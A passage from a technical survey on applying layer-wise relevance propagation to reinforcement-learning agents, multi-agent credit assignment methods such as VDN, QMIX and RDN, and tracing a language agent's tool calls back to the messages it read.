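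Lapuschkin and colleagues also tracked relevance during a failure near the end of one game, when the paddle slid halfway off the right edge of the screen and the ball went past it. The network kept choosing "right", which changed nothing on the screen, so it received the same input and made the same choice again. Relevance on the paddle had peaked about ten steps before this deadlock, and it fell to almost nothing once the ball was gone. The relevance maps therefore show that the paddle no longer contributed to the score at that point. They attribute the failure to a shortage of training data from screens with few bricks left.

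Repeating the Breakout analysis with the size of the gradient in place of LRP gave maps that highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. They did not respond to the tunnel at all, so they did not show the change of strategy. This does not prove that the LRP maps are right, because a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. The LRP maps are also better evidence of which objects the network responded to than of why it preferred "left" to "right", because the upper layers use the z-plus rule.

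### Comparing policies on the same frames

Two policies that each play their own games meet different situations, and their relevance maps may differ for that reason alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this by recording 2,000 frames played by a fully trained network. They took 500 frames from the early part and 500 from the late part, then ran the networks saved at 200 stages of training on all of them. A network at an early stage would hardly ever dig a tunnel itself, but running it on the recorded frames shows whether it responds to one.

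The networks responded to the ball before they could control the paddle well enough to play. A smaller network with one dense layer responded to the ball and paddle early but never to the tunnel, and it returned three balls out of four. These networks learn from a store of past situations called the replay memory. With 5 million situations in memory, the shift towards the tunnel came later and more abruptly than with 50,000.

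Beylier and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure. They call an object's summed relevance "attention", which is unrelated to attention weights. For each frame, they find the neurons in the last hidden layer that hold 90% of the relevance, explain each one separately, and add up the results for each object. Because LRP rules scale with the relevance they start from, these sums are the same as those from an ordinary map that leaves out the least relevant neurons.

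Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Atari games. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values from a replay memory, while A2C and PPO learn a policy from recent play. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the others, though QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which had received little relevance, affected none of the agents. This control rules out the possibility that any unfamiliar colour would have disrupted the DQN and QR-DQN agents.

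Such checks are rare. Beylier and colleagues cite a study by Atrey and co-workers, who found that researchers had tested only 7% of their interpretability claims by experiment.

Their second case used three versions of Pong that look almost the same but reward different things. One version adds a second ball that earns nothing. For agents trained on it, that ball still received some relevance, which suggests that they had not learnt to ignore it. To test this, the researchers made both balls arrive at the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Over 100 trials with 20 agents per version, the agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, and those trained with the worthless ball still sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. An analyst needs this kind of evidence before saying that a policy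 relies on a distraction.

An object's total relevance does not show whether the network used it together with something else. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, an earlier version of the Pong work, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) also counted combinations of objects. For each relevant neuron, they recorded the set of objects whose relevance exceeded a quarter of the highest object's, provided that all other objects had none. The neurons responded mostly to the balls alone, or to a ball together with one of the paddles. For the warehouse robot, the same count could show whether the network used a warning on its own or only together with a camera view of the aisle. The threshold is arbitrary, so the counts are worth repeating with other values.

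In their third case, Beylier and colleagues gave a simulated arm both vision and proprioception, the sense of its own joints and muscles. The arm had to press whichever button matched the colour on a screen. When the buttons never moved, the agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to a redundant sense. In agents trained with buttons that shifted by up to about 10 cm, the buttons received significantly more relevance. But these agents scored only −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the comparison can't separate a change in which sense the agents relied on from a failure to master the task. Moving the buttons for agents that had trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test.

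### A rule that keeps only the largest contribution

Maps of busy scenes can be hard to read because nearly everything gets some relevance. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) changes the rule for convolutional layers so that each neuron passes all its relevance to the one input that contributed most to its sum, meaning the largest product of weight and activation. The dense layers and the first convolutional layer keep the z-plus rule. Relevance still adds up to the output, which would not be true if the analyst deleted the smaller values from a finished map.

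The researchers compared single frames from three Atari games by eye. In the driving game Enduro, z-plus highlighted the cars and the edges of the road, while the selective rule highlighted only the cars in front of the player. In Space Invaders, the selective rule left out the obstacles the player can hide behind, and Huber and colleagues suggest that a good strategy may not need them. The map only weakly supports that idea, because the rule discards every contribution except the largest. If two inputs contribute 5 and 4.9, the first receives all the relevance and the second none, and raising the second by 0.2 reverses this. Applied to messages, the rule could hide a teammate whose warning was almost as strong as another's. The rule may help people interpret an image, but comparing teammates fairly requires the smaller contributions too.

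Their other contribution is a rule for duelling networks, which compute a Q-value in two parts:

Q(s, a) = S(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A over all actions

S(s) is the value of the situation and A(s, a) is the advantage of the action. The last two terms together form an adjusted advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the average one. Huber and colleagues divide the Q-value between the situation and the adjusted advantage in proportion to their positive parts. If the situation has a value of 8 and the adjusted advantage is 1, a Q-value of 9 splits into 8 and 1. The analyst can then map the two parts separately to see what made the situation good and what made the action better than its alternatives.

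The rule can give misleading results when values are negative. If the situation is worth −3 and the adjusted advantage is 1, the Q-value is −2, and the rule assigns all −2 to the advantage, although the action was better than average. The epsilon rule would assign −3 to the situation and 1 to the advantage. If the question is about the choice of action, explaining the adjusted advantage alone is simpler still.

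### Which parts of its body a robot's policy relies on

A flat list of numbers often hides the structure of an agent's observation. In the University of Alberta thesis *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (2022), Taghian Jazi turned the observations of two simulated running robots into graphs of body parts and the connections between them. The policy was a graph network, in which each part updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The thesis used code from *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), in which Baldassarre and Azizpour compared LRP with gradient methods on a toy dataset and a chemistry task.

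A robot's action is a list of torques, one for each joint. Taghian Jazi explained each torque separately, averaged the relevance maps over 20 episodes for each of ten trained agents, and scaled each torque's relevances by the largest one. In the two-legged robot HalfCheetah, the torso received the most relevance from every torque except the back thigh's. This makes sense because the reward depends on how fast the torso moves forward.

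To check the maps, he hid one part's readings from the agent and retrained it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, hiding the torso or the back thigh, the two parts with the most relevance, hurt learning the most. In Walker2D, a robot that walks upright, the agent could not learn at all without the torso's readings. But hiding the left leg, which had received little relevance, hurt about as much as hiding parts with more. He also blocked one joint at a time, and Walker2D did better than normal when it could not use its left thigh joint, even though that joint had a high score.

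Both the mismatches and the matches are weaker evidence about the maps than they look, because retraining shows whether some policy can do the task without a part, whereas the map describes the policy that was trained with it. A policy may depend heavily on a joint that another policy could do without. The retrained agents also used ordinary dense networks instead of graph networks. Hiding the readings from the original policy, without retraining, would have tested the maps directly.

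The score for joints doesn't measure how much the robot needs a joint, whether or not the score is scaled. It averages the relevance that one torque distributes over all body parts. Conservation makes those relevances add up to the torque, apart from what biases absorb, so the average mostly reflects how large the torque is. Dividing the average by the largest share instead measures how evenly the relevance is spread.

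The thesis shows recovery from faults in its learning curves. Hiding the readings of HalfCheetah's front shin slowed early training, but the robot later caught up with those that had lost less important parts. Taghian Jazi proposes comparing relevance before and after such a recovery, and comparing two policies to explain why one does better, but he does neither in his experiments. A later journal article, *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains by using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, 2024), lists telling policies apart and reasoning about recovery among the insights of the method. A convincing demonstration would run the original and the recovered policy on the same recorded states, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for Breakout, and check whether relevance had moved from the broken part to the parts that compensated for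 it.

### Paths through a team

None of the trained agents described so far had teammates. The closest thing to another agent was the opponent's paddle in Pong, which gained relevance during training before the agent's own paddle did. Poupart and colleagues proposed using LRP for teams but did not test it. The next two examples therefore use calculations with invented numbers to show how the single-agent steps carry over to teams.

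A graph network suits a team because each robot can be a node and each communication link an edge. In every layer, a robot combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers its action can depend on robots two links away. Ordinary LRP gives each robot's input a share of the relevance, summed over all the routes by which it arrived.

Schnake and co-workers developed GNN-LRP to keep the routes apart, in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). It scores walks, which are sequences that name one node per layer, such as C to B to A. For a simple graph network, the step back from robot K to robot J is

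Rⱼ = Σₖ [λ_JK hⱼwⱼₖ↑ / Σ_J′ Σⱼ′ λ_J′K hⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ↑] Rₖ

The index j runs over the numbers that J holds and k over those that K holds, h is a number's value, and λ_JK is the strength of the link. The denominator sums the contributions of K and all its neighbours. The arrow marks weights that the chosen rule may change, as the gamma rule does. The step is ordinary LRP, except that the analyst keeps only the relevance of the next robot on the path, sets the rest to zero and repeats the step one layer down. Schnake and co-workers justify the procedure with Deep Taylor decomposition, so that theory's weaknesses also apply to it.

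Suppose robot A can talk to B, and B to C, but A and C are out of range of each other. Each holds one number: A has 1, B has 1, and C, which has seen the fallen shelf, has 4. In the first layer, every robot adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, so A holds 1 + 1 = 2 and B holds 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. In the second layer, A's score for "wait" is B's number minus its own, 6 − 2 = 4. With LRP-0, B's number receives a relevance of 6 and A's receives −2. Dividing these among the original inputs gives five paths:

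| Path | Relevance |
|---|---|
| C → B → A | 4 |
| B → B → A | 1 |
| A → B → A | 1 |
| B → A → A | −1 |
| A → A → A | −1 |
| Sum | 4 |

The ordinary map adds up the relevance of all paths that start at the same robot, which gives C a relevance of 4 and both A and B a relevance of 0. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that B played no part, although C's warning could reach A only through B. B's relevance is 0 because its own observation raised the score along one path and lowered it equally along another.

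The paths can also be used to predict how A's score changes if the link between A and B fails. Four paths use the link, and their relevances add up to 4 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5. Without the link, A's number after the first layer is 1 and its score is −1, which is 5 lower. The match is exact because no ReLU switches on or off in this example. In a trained network, it is better to measure the effect by cutting the link and running the policy again.

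The number of paths grows quickly. With eight robots that all hear each other and three layers, 8³ = 512 paths lead to one robot's action. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents two algorithms that find the most relevant paths in polynomial time, where earlier methods needed exponential time. One is exact for paths between single neurons, and the other is approximate for paths between whole nodes, which are the paths we need because each robot is a node. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) shows how to add up the relevance of the paths within a chosen group of nodes, which could give a total for a sub-team.

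### One token per teammate and enemy

A transformer policy can receive its observation as a set of tokens, one for each entity the agent perceives. In a StarCraft battle, an agent might have a token for itself, one for each teammate and one for each enemy, with features such as distance and health. It is then natural to sum relevance within each token.

Suppose one attention layer computes the lead of "attack" over "retreat" from three tokens. The agent's own token has a logit of 0, and the teammate's and the enemy's have a logit of ln 2, so the attention weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The values are 5, 10 and −5. The lead is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. The two attention rule sets divide it as follows:

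| Token | Through the value | Through query and key | AttnLRP total | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Teammate | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.49 | 4 |
| Enemy | −1.00 | −0.55 | −1.55 | −2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns adds up to 3, apart from rounding. Under both rule sets, the teammate favoured attacking and the enemy favoured retreating. The enemy's key has a negative share because attention to the enemy lowered the lead. The key shares depend on the zero point of the logits, so a claim based on them alone needs to be checked with centred logits, as described in the section on attention rules.

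In this example, a teammate's share of the relevance comes from what the agent observes about that teammate. To see which observation mattered, the analyst can split the relevance of the teammate's token by feature. A high share on the teammate's health and almost none on its distance would suggest that the agent attacks when its partner is strong, however far away it is. Changing the health value and running the policy again would test this.

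In a network with two or more attention layers, the teammate's token may carry information about the enemy after the first layer. A map that stops at the last layer can then credit the teammate with something the agent learnt from the enemy's token, so the relevance has to be propagated back to the input features. If the analyst also wants the route the relevance takes, an attention layer can be treated as a graph in which every token links to every other, and the path method above applies if the attention weights are held constant. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes its algorithms as applicable to any feed-forward network.

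### Intentions and absent teammates

Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the relevance above the brick wall clearly reveals the Breakout agent's strategy. They had also watched the agent play, and its behaviour supports their interpretation. Without such evidence, a relevance map doesn't show an agent's plan or goal. Suppose a map attributes much of robot A's score for entering an aisle to the position of robot B, which is already there. A may have learnt to help teammates that are stuck, or it may have learnt that an aisle with a robot in it is usually clear. The two policies could produce the same map. Replaying the scene with B stuck and with B passing through normally would help to separate them, because only the helping policy has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

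Conversely, an agent can matter even when its share of the relevance is zero. LRP-0 assigns no relevance to a silence encoded as zeros, yet if C fell silent in the example with three robots, A's score for "wait" would drop from 4 to 0. The same problem arises when a unit dies or moves out of sight and the code fills its token with zeros.

The tunnel in Breakout is also an absence, since it consists of missing bricks. It received relevance only because the w-squared rule ignores pixel values, so the map can show that the network used that part of the screen, but not that it mattered because the bricks were missing.

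Averages over many scenes can also hide the effects of absences. Beylier and colleagues kept only frames in which every object they were studying was present, which makes the sums comparable but removes the frames where a missing object might have changed the action. To study a teammate's influence, the analyst can collect pairs of similar moments, one with the teammate present or giving a warning and one without, and compare the policy's scores before looking at any relevance map. If the scores differ, the teammate matters in both moments, however much relevance the map assigns it in the moment without its presence or warning.

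## Dividing a team's value among its agents

A relevance map of a policy explains one agent's action. During training, a critic also estimates a value shared by the whole team, and LRP can divide that value among the agents. The one published method that does this uses the shares to train the agents. Training only requires the shares to rank each agent's own actions correctly, so shares that work for training may not compare agents correctly, as a good explanation must.

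### VDN, QMIX and agents the task does not need

Credit assignment is difficult because every agent learns from the same reward. If one robot clears a fallen shelf while another sits at its charging station, both are rewarded, and the second may learn that charging leads to reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this a spurious reward. In their experiments, training the whole team as one large agent caused a different failure, the lazy agent problem. One agent learnt a useful policy and the other stayed idle, because its clumsy attempts would have lowered the team's reward.

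Their method, VDN, approximates the team's value by a sum:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Each agent's network receives only that agent's history hᵢ. Training compares the sum of the agents' values Qᵢ with the team's return and sends the gradient back through the addition, so no agent needs its own reward. After training, each agent takes its highest-valued action, which also maximises the sum. QMIX keeps this guarantee but replaces the sum with the mixing network described earlier, whose output never falls when an agent's value rises. Sunehag and colleagues do not require any Qᵢ to be the expected return of a real reward, so training does not ensure that these values measure the agents' contributions.

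Both methods have trouble when a team has more agents than its task needs. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents that can each repair one broken part of a machine or do nothing. The machine runs if either part works. Suppose a breakdown costs 100 and each repair costs 10. The table gives the true rewards and the closest fits that a sum and a monotonic mixer can achieve, measured by squared error over all four joint actions.

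| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −100 | −75 | −100 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −10 | −35 | −13.3 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −10 | −35 | −13.3 |
| Both repair | −20 | 5 | −13.3 |

VDN assigns repairing a value 40 higher than doing nothing for each agent, so both repair and the team wastes 10. QMIX requires each agent's better action to be better whatever the other agent does. Here a repair improves the reward only if the other agent does nothing, so the best monotonic fit gives all three successful combinations the same value and doesn't reflect that one repair is enough. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that neither method can represent the best joint action. That is slightly too strong, because either could rank a single repair first if it assigned very inaccurate values to the other combinations, but a fit that weights all four rewards equally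 does not produce that ranking.

They also trained teams to maintain a machine with four parts, and compared the costs with those of a nearly optimal central planner. When all four parts had to work, the decentralised algorithms cost 0.3% more than the planner on average. When one working part was enough, they cost 10.3% more. In that case, the best VDN policy cost 15.4% more than the planner, the best QMIX policy 12.5% more, and the best policy of an actor-critic method 6.3% more. Redundancy therefore makes coordination harder in general, and the restrictions of VDN and QMIX are only part of the reason.

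### The relevance decomposition network

Singh and Rosman (2023), in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, propose the relevance decomposition network (RDN), which learns the team's value first and divides it afterwards. Singh's master's dissertation, *Improving central value functions for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022), gives the details. Training repeats four steps:

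1. The agents act and store what happened. Each has a recurrent network that estimates Q-values from its own observations. It usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one.
2. A critic learns the team's value Q_tot from the joined observations and actions of all agents. Its target is r + γQ′_tot, where r is the team's reward and Q′_tot is the value that an older copy of the critic gives to the next step.
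3. LRP with the epsilon rule divides the critic's output among all its inputs. The sum over agent i's observation and action gives that agent's target, Q̃ᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ, where k runs over agent i's inputs.
4. Each agent's network adjusts its value for the action it took to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − Q̃ᵢ)².

If the two-agent network from the earlier sections were the critic, agent 1 would train towards 6 and agent 2 towards −4. RDN's critic has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For each agent, it receives the last four observations, the current action and a code that identifies the agent. It doesn't use the full state of the game, which QMIX's mixer needs. In VDN and QMIX, the error in the team's value is backpropagated directly into the agents' networks, whereas RDN's agents learn only from their shares.

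Singh and Rosman want this separation because a few agents may deserve nearly all the credit. They argue that VDN and QMIX have difficulty learning such unequal weights, so each agent's value fluctuates during training and the policies become unstable. They expect LRP to identify the important agents more reliably, but offer no proof.

They also assume a linear relationship between the agents' individual rewards and the team's reward. This assumption fails when agents are redundant. If either of two robots can move the shelf, each is worth 1 alone, but together they are still worth 1. The critic can learn this because it is not limited to sums, but its output must still be divided into one share per agent. These shares do not guarantee that the team takes its best joint action when every agent maximises its own share, whereas VDN and QMIX do guarantee this for the team values they have learnt.

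Another weakness is that relevance goes to the agent whose inputs the critic used, which may not be the agent that did the work. If robot 1's camera shows robot 2 lifting the shelf, and the critic bases its high value on that camera, robot 1 receives the credit and the spurious reward problem returns. StarCraft agents observe the health and distance of every unit in view, so one enemy's lost health appears in many agents' inputs. Summing only the relevance of each agent's action would avoid this but leave much of the value unassigned.

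### Tests on StarCraft maps

The main tests use a StarCraft map where each side has 20 zerglings (small fighting units) and 4 banelings, which explode on contact and damage all nearby enemies. The best plan is for the zerglings to step aside and let the banelings through. Singh made three more maps on which the learning team has 15, 10 or no zerglings, and trained each algorithm eight times.

RDN outperformed the other methods on all four maps. Both works show the win rates only in graphs, so its exact lead is hard to determine. VDN improved as the number of zerglings fell, and with none it did about as well as RDN. QMIX varied the most between training runs. It also did worse than a version that ignores the state, both with 15 zerglings and with none, which supports the claim that the full state becomes hard to use. In a small game where two agents each choose a row or column twice, only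 RDN settled on the best payoff in every run.

However, the maps differ in more than redundancy. The enemy always has 20 zerglings and 4 banelings, so a team with no zerglings faces 24 opponents with 4 units. Every algorithm, including RDN, did worse with no zerglings than with 10. Singh and Rosman suspect that a few extra agents help exploration early in training. Being outnumbered six to one seems a simpler explanation, and it would mean the zerglings were not entirely redundant. The evidence on instability is also mixed. The 2023 paper reports that the variance of both VDN and QMIX grows with redundancy, while the dissertation's discussion of the percentiles reports only a small spread for VDN.

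The experiments also can't separate the effect of LRP from the effect of training a separate critic. Giving every agent an equal part of Q_tot would have been a useful baseline, because beating it would show that LRP's shares carry information about individual agents. If the critic uses ReLUs, gradient times input would be another useful baseline, since it gives almost the same targets as the epsilon rule when ε is small.

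Singh and Rosman did not test the shares as explanations either. They could have checked whether banelings receive more relevance than zerglings, and whether removing a unit with a large share lowers the critic's value. Their results are evidence that relevance can be used to train a team on one family of maps, but they don't show whether it correctly identifies which units were responsible for winning the battle. That depends on the propagation rule.

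### What two interchangeable agents are owed

Let xᵢ be 1 if robot i helps to move the shelf and 0 if it does not. A small critic can express that either robot is enough:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With both robots helping, the first neuron outputs 2, the second outputs 1, and f is 1. LRP-0 gives the first neuron a relevance of 2 and splits it equally, so each robot receives 1. The second neuron has a relevance of −1 and a weighted sum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so each robot receives −1 from it and the bias receives +1. In total, each robot has a relevance of 0 and the bias has a relevance of 1, the whole value of f.

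This matches the leave-one-out scores, because removing either robot leaves f at 1. But if the analyst spreads the bias's share equally over the robots, each receives 1/2. The z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions, also gives each robot 1/2, as does the Shapley value, which averages a robot's contribution over all possible teams.

The gamma rule lies in between. With γ = 0.25 each robot receives about 0.28 and the bias 0.44, and with γ = 1 each receives 0.44 and the bias 0.11. The network and the situation are the same throughout, so the choice of rule determines how much relevance the redundant agents receive.

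Two variations show how far the agreement extends. In the first, the shelf needs both robots, so f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). In the second, one robot at full strength is enough, but robot 2 helps at half strength, so x₂ = 0.5. The output is 1 in all three cases. Each cell lists robot 1's share first.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed | Robot 2 at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
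| LRP-0, bias spread equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| z-plus | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

LRP-0 distinguishes spare robots from indispensable ones in the first two cases, but z-plus and the Shapley value do not. In the third case no two methods agree, so the earlier matches came from the symmetry of the example. Choosing z-plus does not make LRP an efficient way to compute Shapley values.

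Robots that each have a share of 0 also can't always be removed together. When either of two robots is enough for the task, each has a share of 0, but removing both lowers f from 1 to 0. An analyst who uses LRP-0 to find spare agents should therefore remove them one at a time and recompute the map after each removal.

The choice also affects training. Suppose each robot that helps loses 0.1 of reward. Under LRP-0, a robot whose teammate helps gets −0.1 for joining in and 0 for staying away, so it learns to stay away. If both robots stay away, either would get 0.9 by helping alone, so both may start helping again. With equal halves, a robot that helps gets 0.4 when its teammate helps and 0.9 when it does not, so both robots always help. This is stable but wastes 0.1, much as VDN wastes a repair.

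RDN uses the epsilon rule, which is close to LRP-0 and gives spare agents almost nothing. That may have helped RDN with the zerglings, but it could also have made training less steady, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The rule also undermines Singh and Rosman's claim that the shares approximately add up to Q_tot, since the robots' targets in the example add up to 0 while the critic's value is 1.

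### Shapley values and counterfactual credit

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the Shapley value of agent i in a team of n:

φᵢ = Σ_K [|K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] × [v(K and i) − v(K)]

K runs over all groups of teammates without i, |K| is the size of the group, and v is the value the group achieves. The formula gives the same result as adding the agents one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in value when agent i joins. When either robot alone is enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each averages 1/2.

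The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never changes any group's value gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. A robot whose teammate could replace it still gets a share for what it could have done, because it would matter if the teammate were absent. Leave-one-out scores omit this potential contribution because they measure only what the team would lose without the agent.

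An exact calculation requires evaluating 256 groups of agents for a team of 8 and almost 17 million for the 24 agents on the original zergling map, while LRP needs one backward pass for either team. The exact result also depends on what replaces the missing agents, as in any removal test.

Selmonaj and colleagues adapt the idea to cases where no value function is available. Their method, Intended Cooperation Values, carries out the agents' actions one at a time in different orders and measures how each action changes the remaining agents' policies, for instance whether they become more certain about what to do. If one player opens a lock and a teammate becomes surer of taking the new path, the first player gets credit.

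The method needs only the policies, but its computing time grows even faster with the number of agents than that of ordinary Shapley values. It must also reconstruct the states between one agent's action and the next, which may be possible only approximately when agents act simultaneously. A teammate's confidence is an indirect measure of success, because an agent can become more certain of a bad plan.

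COMA, an actor-critic method from 2018, uses counterfactual credit during training. As Singh describes it, the method compares the critic's value of the joint action with the average value over agent i's alternatives, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a** without aᵢ, b))

The index b runs over agent i's possible actions, and πᵢ gives their probabilities. When either robot alone is enough and the other is helping, all of agent i's actions have the same value, so its credit is 0, as under LRP-0.

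Marginal credit can be correct for one decision and still fail to train a team well. On four other StarCraft maps, Singh found that COMA, which uses this credit, generally did poorly. On the hardest map, its median win rate was 0%, compared with 29% for a plain actor-critic method without this credit and 64% for QMIX.

### Randomising an agent's actions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, present EMAI, a method that explains trained teams without access to their networks' weights or values. EMAI adds a masking agent for each team member, which decides at every step whether that member follows its own policy or acts at random. The masking agents learn to keep the team's total reward close to normal and receive a bonus for every member they randomise. They therefore learn to randomise members whose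 actions matter little, so a low probability of randomisation marks an important member.

Training EMAI's masking agents takes the most computation, since it amounts to another multi-agent learning problem in the same simulator. EMAI also runs 500 games to estimate the team's normal reward. After training, it can rate all agents at a given step with one pass through the masking networks.

To test the ratings, Chen and colleagues randomised the top-rated agent's action at every step and measured the change in reward. They divided this by the change when a randomly chosen agent acted at random, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. EMAI scored highest on all seven tasks, which included StarCraft battles, football and navigation, and improved on the other methods by 11% to 118%. Those methods included the agents' own values from QMIX-style training and a gradient method, but not LRP. In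 a battle with 27 agents, they scored close to chance or below it. Adding noise to the observations of EMAI's top-rated agent lowered the reward by 1.41, compared with 0.48 when the best alternative method picked the agent.

The first test favours EMAI because it uses random actions, and EMAI learns from the effect of random actions. The noise test is more independent because it changes observations. Neither test handles redundancy well, since randomising one of two interchangeable agents may change nothing. In the shelf example, the reward would be the same whether EMAI randomised only robot 1's actions or only robot 2's. EMAI might then rate one robot as important and the other as unimportant only because of how training went.

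Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend the masking idea by letting agents share which states they have already tested, so that they do not repeat one another's work. They report higher fidelity than earlier methods on tasks that include football and driving. Their method mainly looks for critical moments rather than comparing agents at one moment. They say that it needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, but their algorithm also updates the agents' policies. An analyst explaining a finished team would have to leave out these updates, because they would change the team being explained.

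The methods differ in what they need and in how they treat the two interchangeable robots:

| Method | What it needs | Cost for n agents | Credit when either robot is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on the critic | The critic's weights and activations | One backward pass | 0 to 0.5 each, depending on the rule |
| COMA's credit | A critic and the policies | One critic value for each alternative action | 0 each |
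| Exact Shapley value | A value for every group of agents | 2ⁿ groups | 0.5 each |
| EMAI | A simulator and the team's actions | Training n masking agents | May favour one robot arbitrarily |

LRP needs the least computation of these methods if a critic already exists, but it explains only the critic's estimate. EMAI learns from rewards earned in the simulator instead of from the team's critic, but it trains its own critic, and errors in that critic can distort its ratings. For a small team, an analyst can check LRP against the Shapley values for the team's critic. With eight agents, it is feasible to compute the critic's value for all 256 groups at a few hundred recorded moments and see which propagation rule, if any, comes close to those Shapley values.

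## Tracing a language agent's action to the messages it read

Agents built on language models usually have no critic whose value could be divided among the agents, but the messages they read and the actions they take are both text. An action is often a tool call, such as reroute(robot=2, aisle=5). AttnLRP can divide the score of one token in that call among all the tokens in the prompt. Adding up the relevance of a message's tokens then gives that message's share of the score, as Poupart and colleagues proposed.

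Suppose a language model now controls the warehouse robot. The analyst can trace one of its actions as follows:

1. Recover the exact sequence of tokens that the model received, and mark where each message begins and ends and who sent it.
2. Find the output token at which the model settled on the action, and choose a rival token that would have led to a different action.
3. Run the model on the recorded text up to that point, and start AttnLRP's backward pass from the score of the chosen token minus the score of the rival.
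4. Add up the relevance by message, and then by sentence within the most relevant messages.
5. Replace the top message with a harmless one and run the model again to see how much the chosen token's lead over the rival changes.

The first step needs care because a prompt may not show who sent what. *POIROT* (2026) describes a system in which language agents consult each other and vote on which agent caused a team's failure. Its software presents an agent's own past messages as the model's turns and every other agent's messages as a user's turns, so several senders can share the same label. The software also stores the sender and recipient of each message, and the analyst should take the spans from such records.

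Some systems deliver a teammate's reply as the result of a tool call. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a call and its result as one component because they form one exchange with the environment. For tracing messages, it is better to separate them, since the agent wrote the call and the teammate wrote the result.

### The token that settles the action

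A tool call contains several decisions, and each can depend on a different message, so the analyst needs one backward pass for each decision. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The choice of the cancellation tool depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first request. In the robot's call, the word "reroute" might depend on one teammate's warning about aisle 4, and the number 5 on another teammate's report that aisle 5 is free.

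The token to explain is the first one at which the two actions differ. The actions drive_on and drive_back, for example, may begin with the same token and first differ at a later one. After that point much of the call is nearly certain, so a relevance map for a closing bracket explains little about the decision.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this kind of comparison to study failures of language models, including single agents that work through long tasks with tools. They found the first token at which the model went wrong and chose as its rival the highest-ranked alternative that led to a correct result when substituted for it. For an ordinary decision, the rival can be the highest-scoring token that begins another available action. The choice of rival had a moderate effect. When they tried three other rivals for each of 12 failures, an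 average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong choice stayed the same.

They also required the wrong token's logit to lead by more than 1, which makes the token at least 2.7 times as probable as its rival. Storing a model's weights at lower precision can shift this lead by up to 0.5, so a smaller lead in the deployed model may disappear in the analyst's copy.

A long message to a teammate may have no decisive token. For such actions, Liu and colleagues add text that presents the real action and an alternative as options A and B, and take the difference between the scores of the two labels. They repeat the calculation with the labels swapped and average the results. AttnLRP could start from the same difference, but its relevance map would then explain how the model answers a question about its action, and that answer may depend on different parts of the prompt than the original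 decision did.

### Formatting tokens and long messages

Tokens that mark the start of the text or a change of speaker often receive much more relevance than ordinary words. Models direct a lot of attention to them whatever the text is about, a pattern known as the attention sink. Tan and colleagues leave these tokens out when they scale their heatmaps, which makes the relevance of the words visible.

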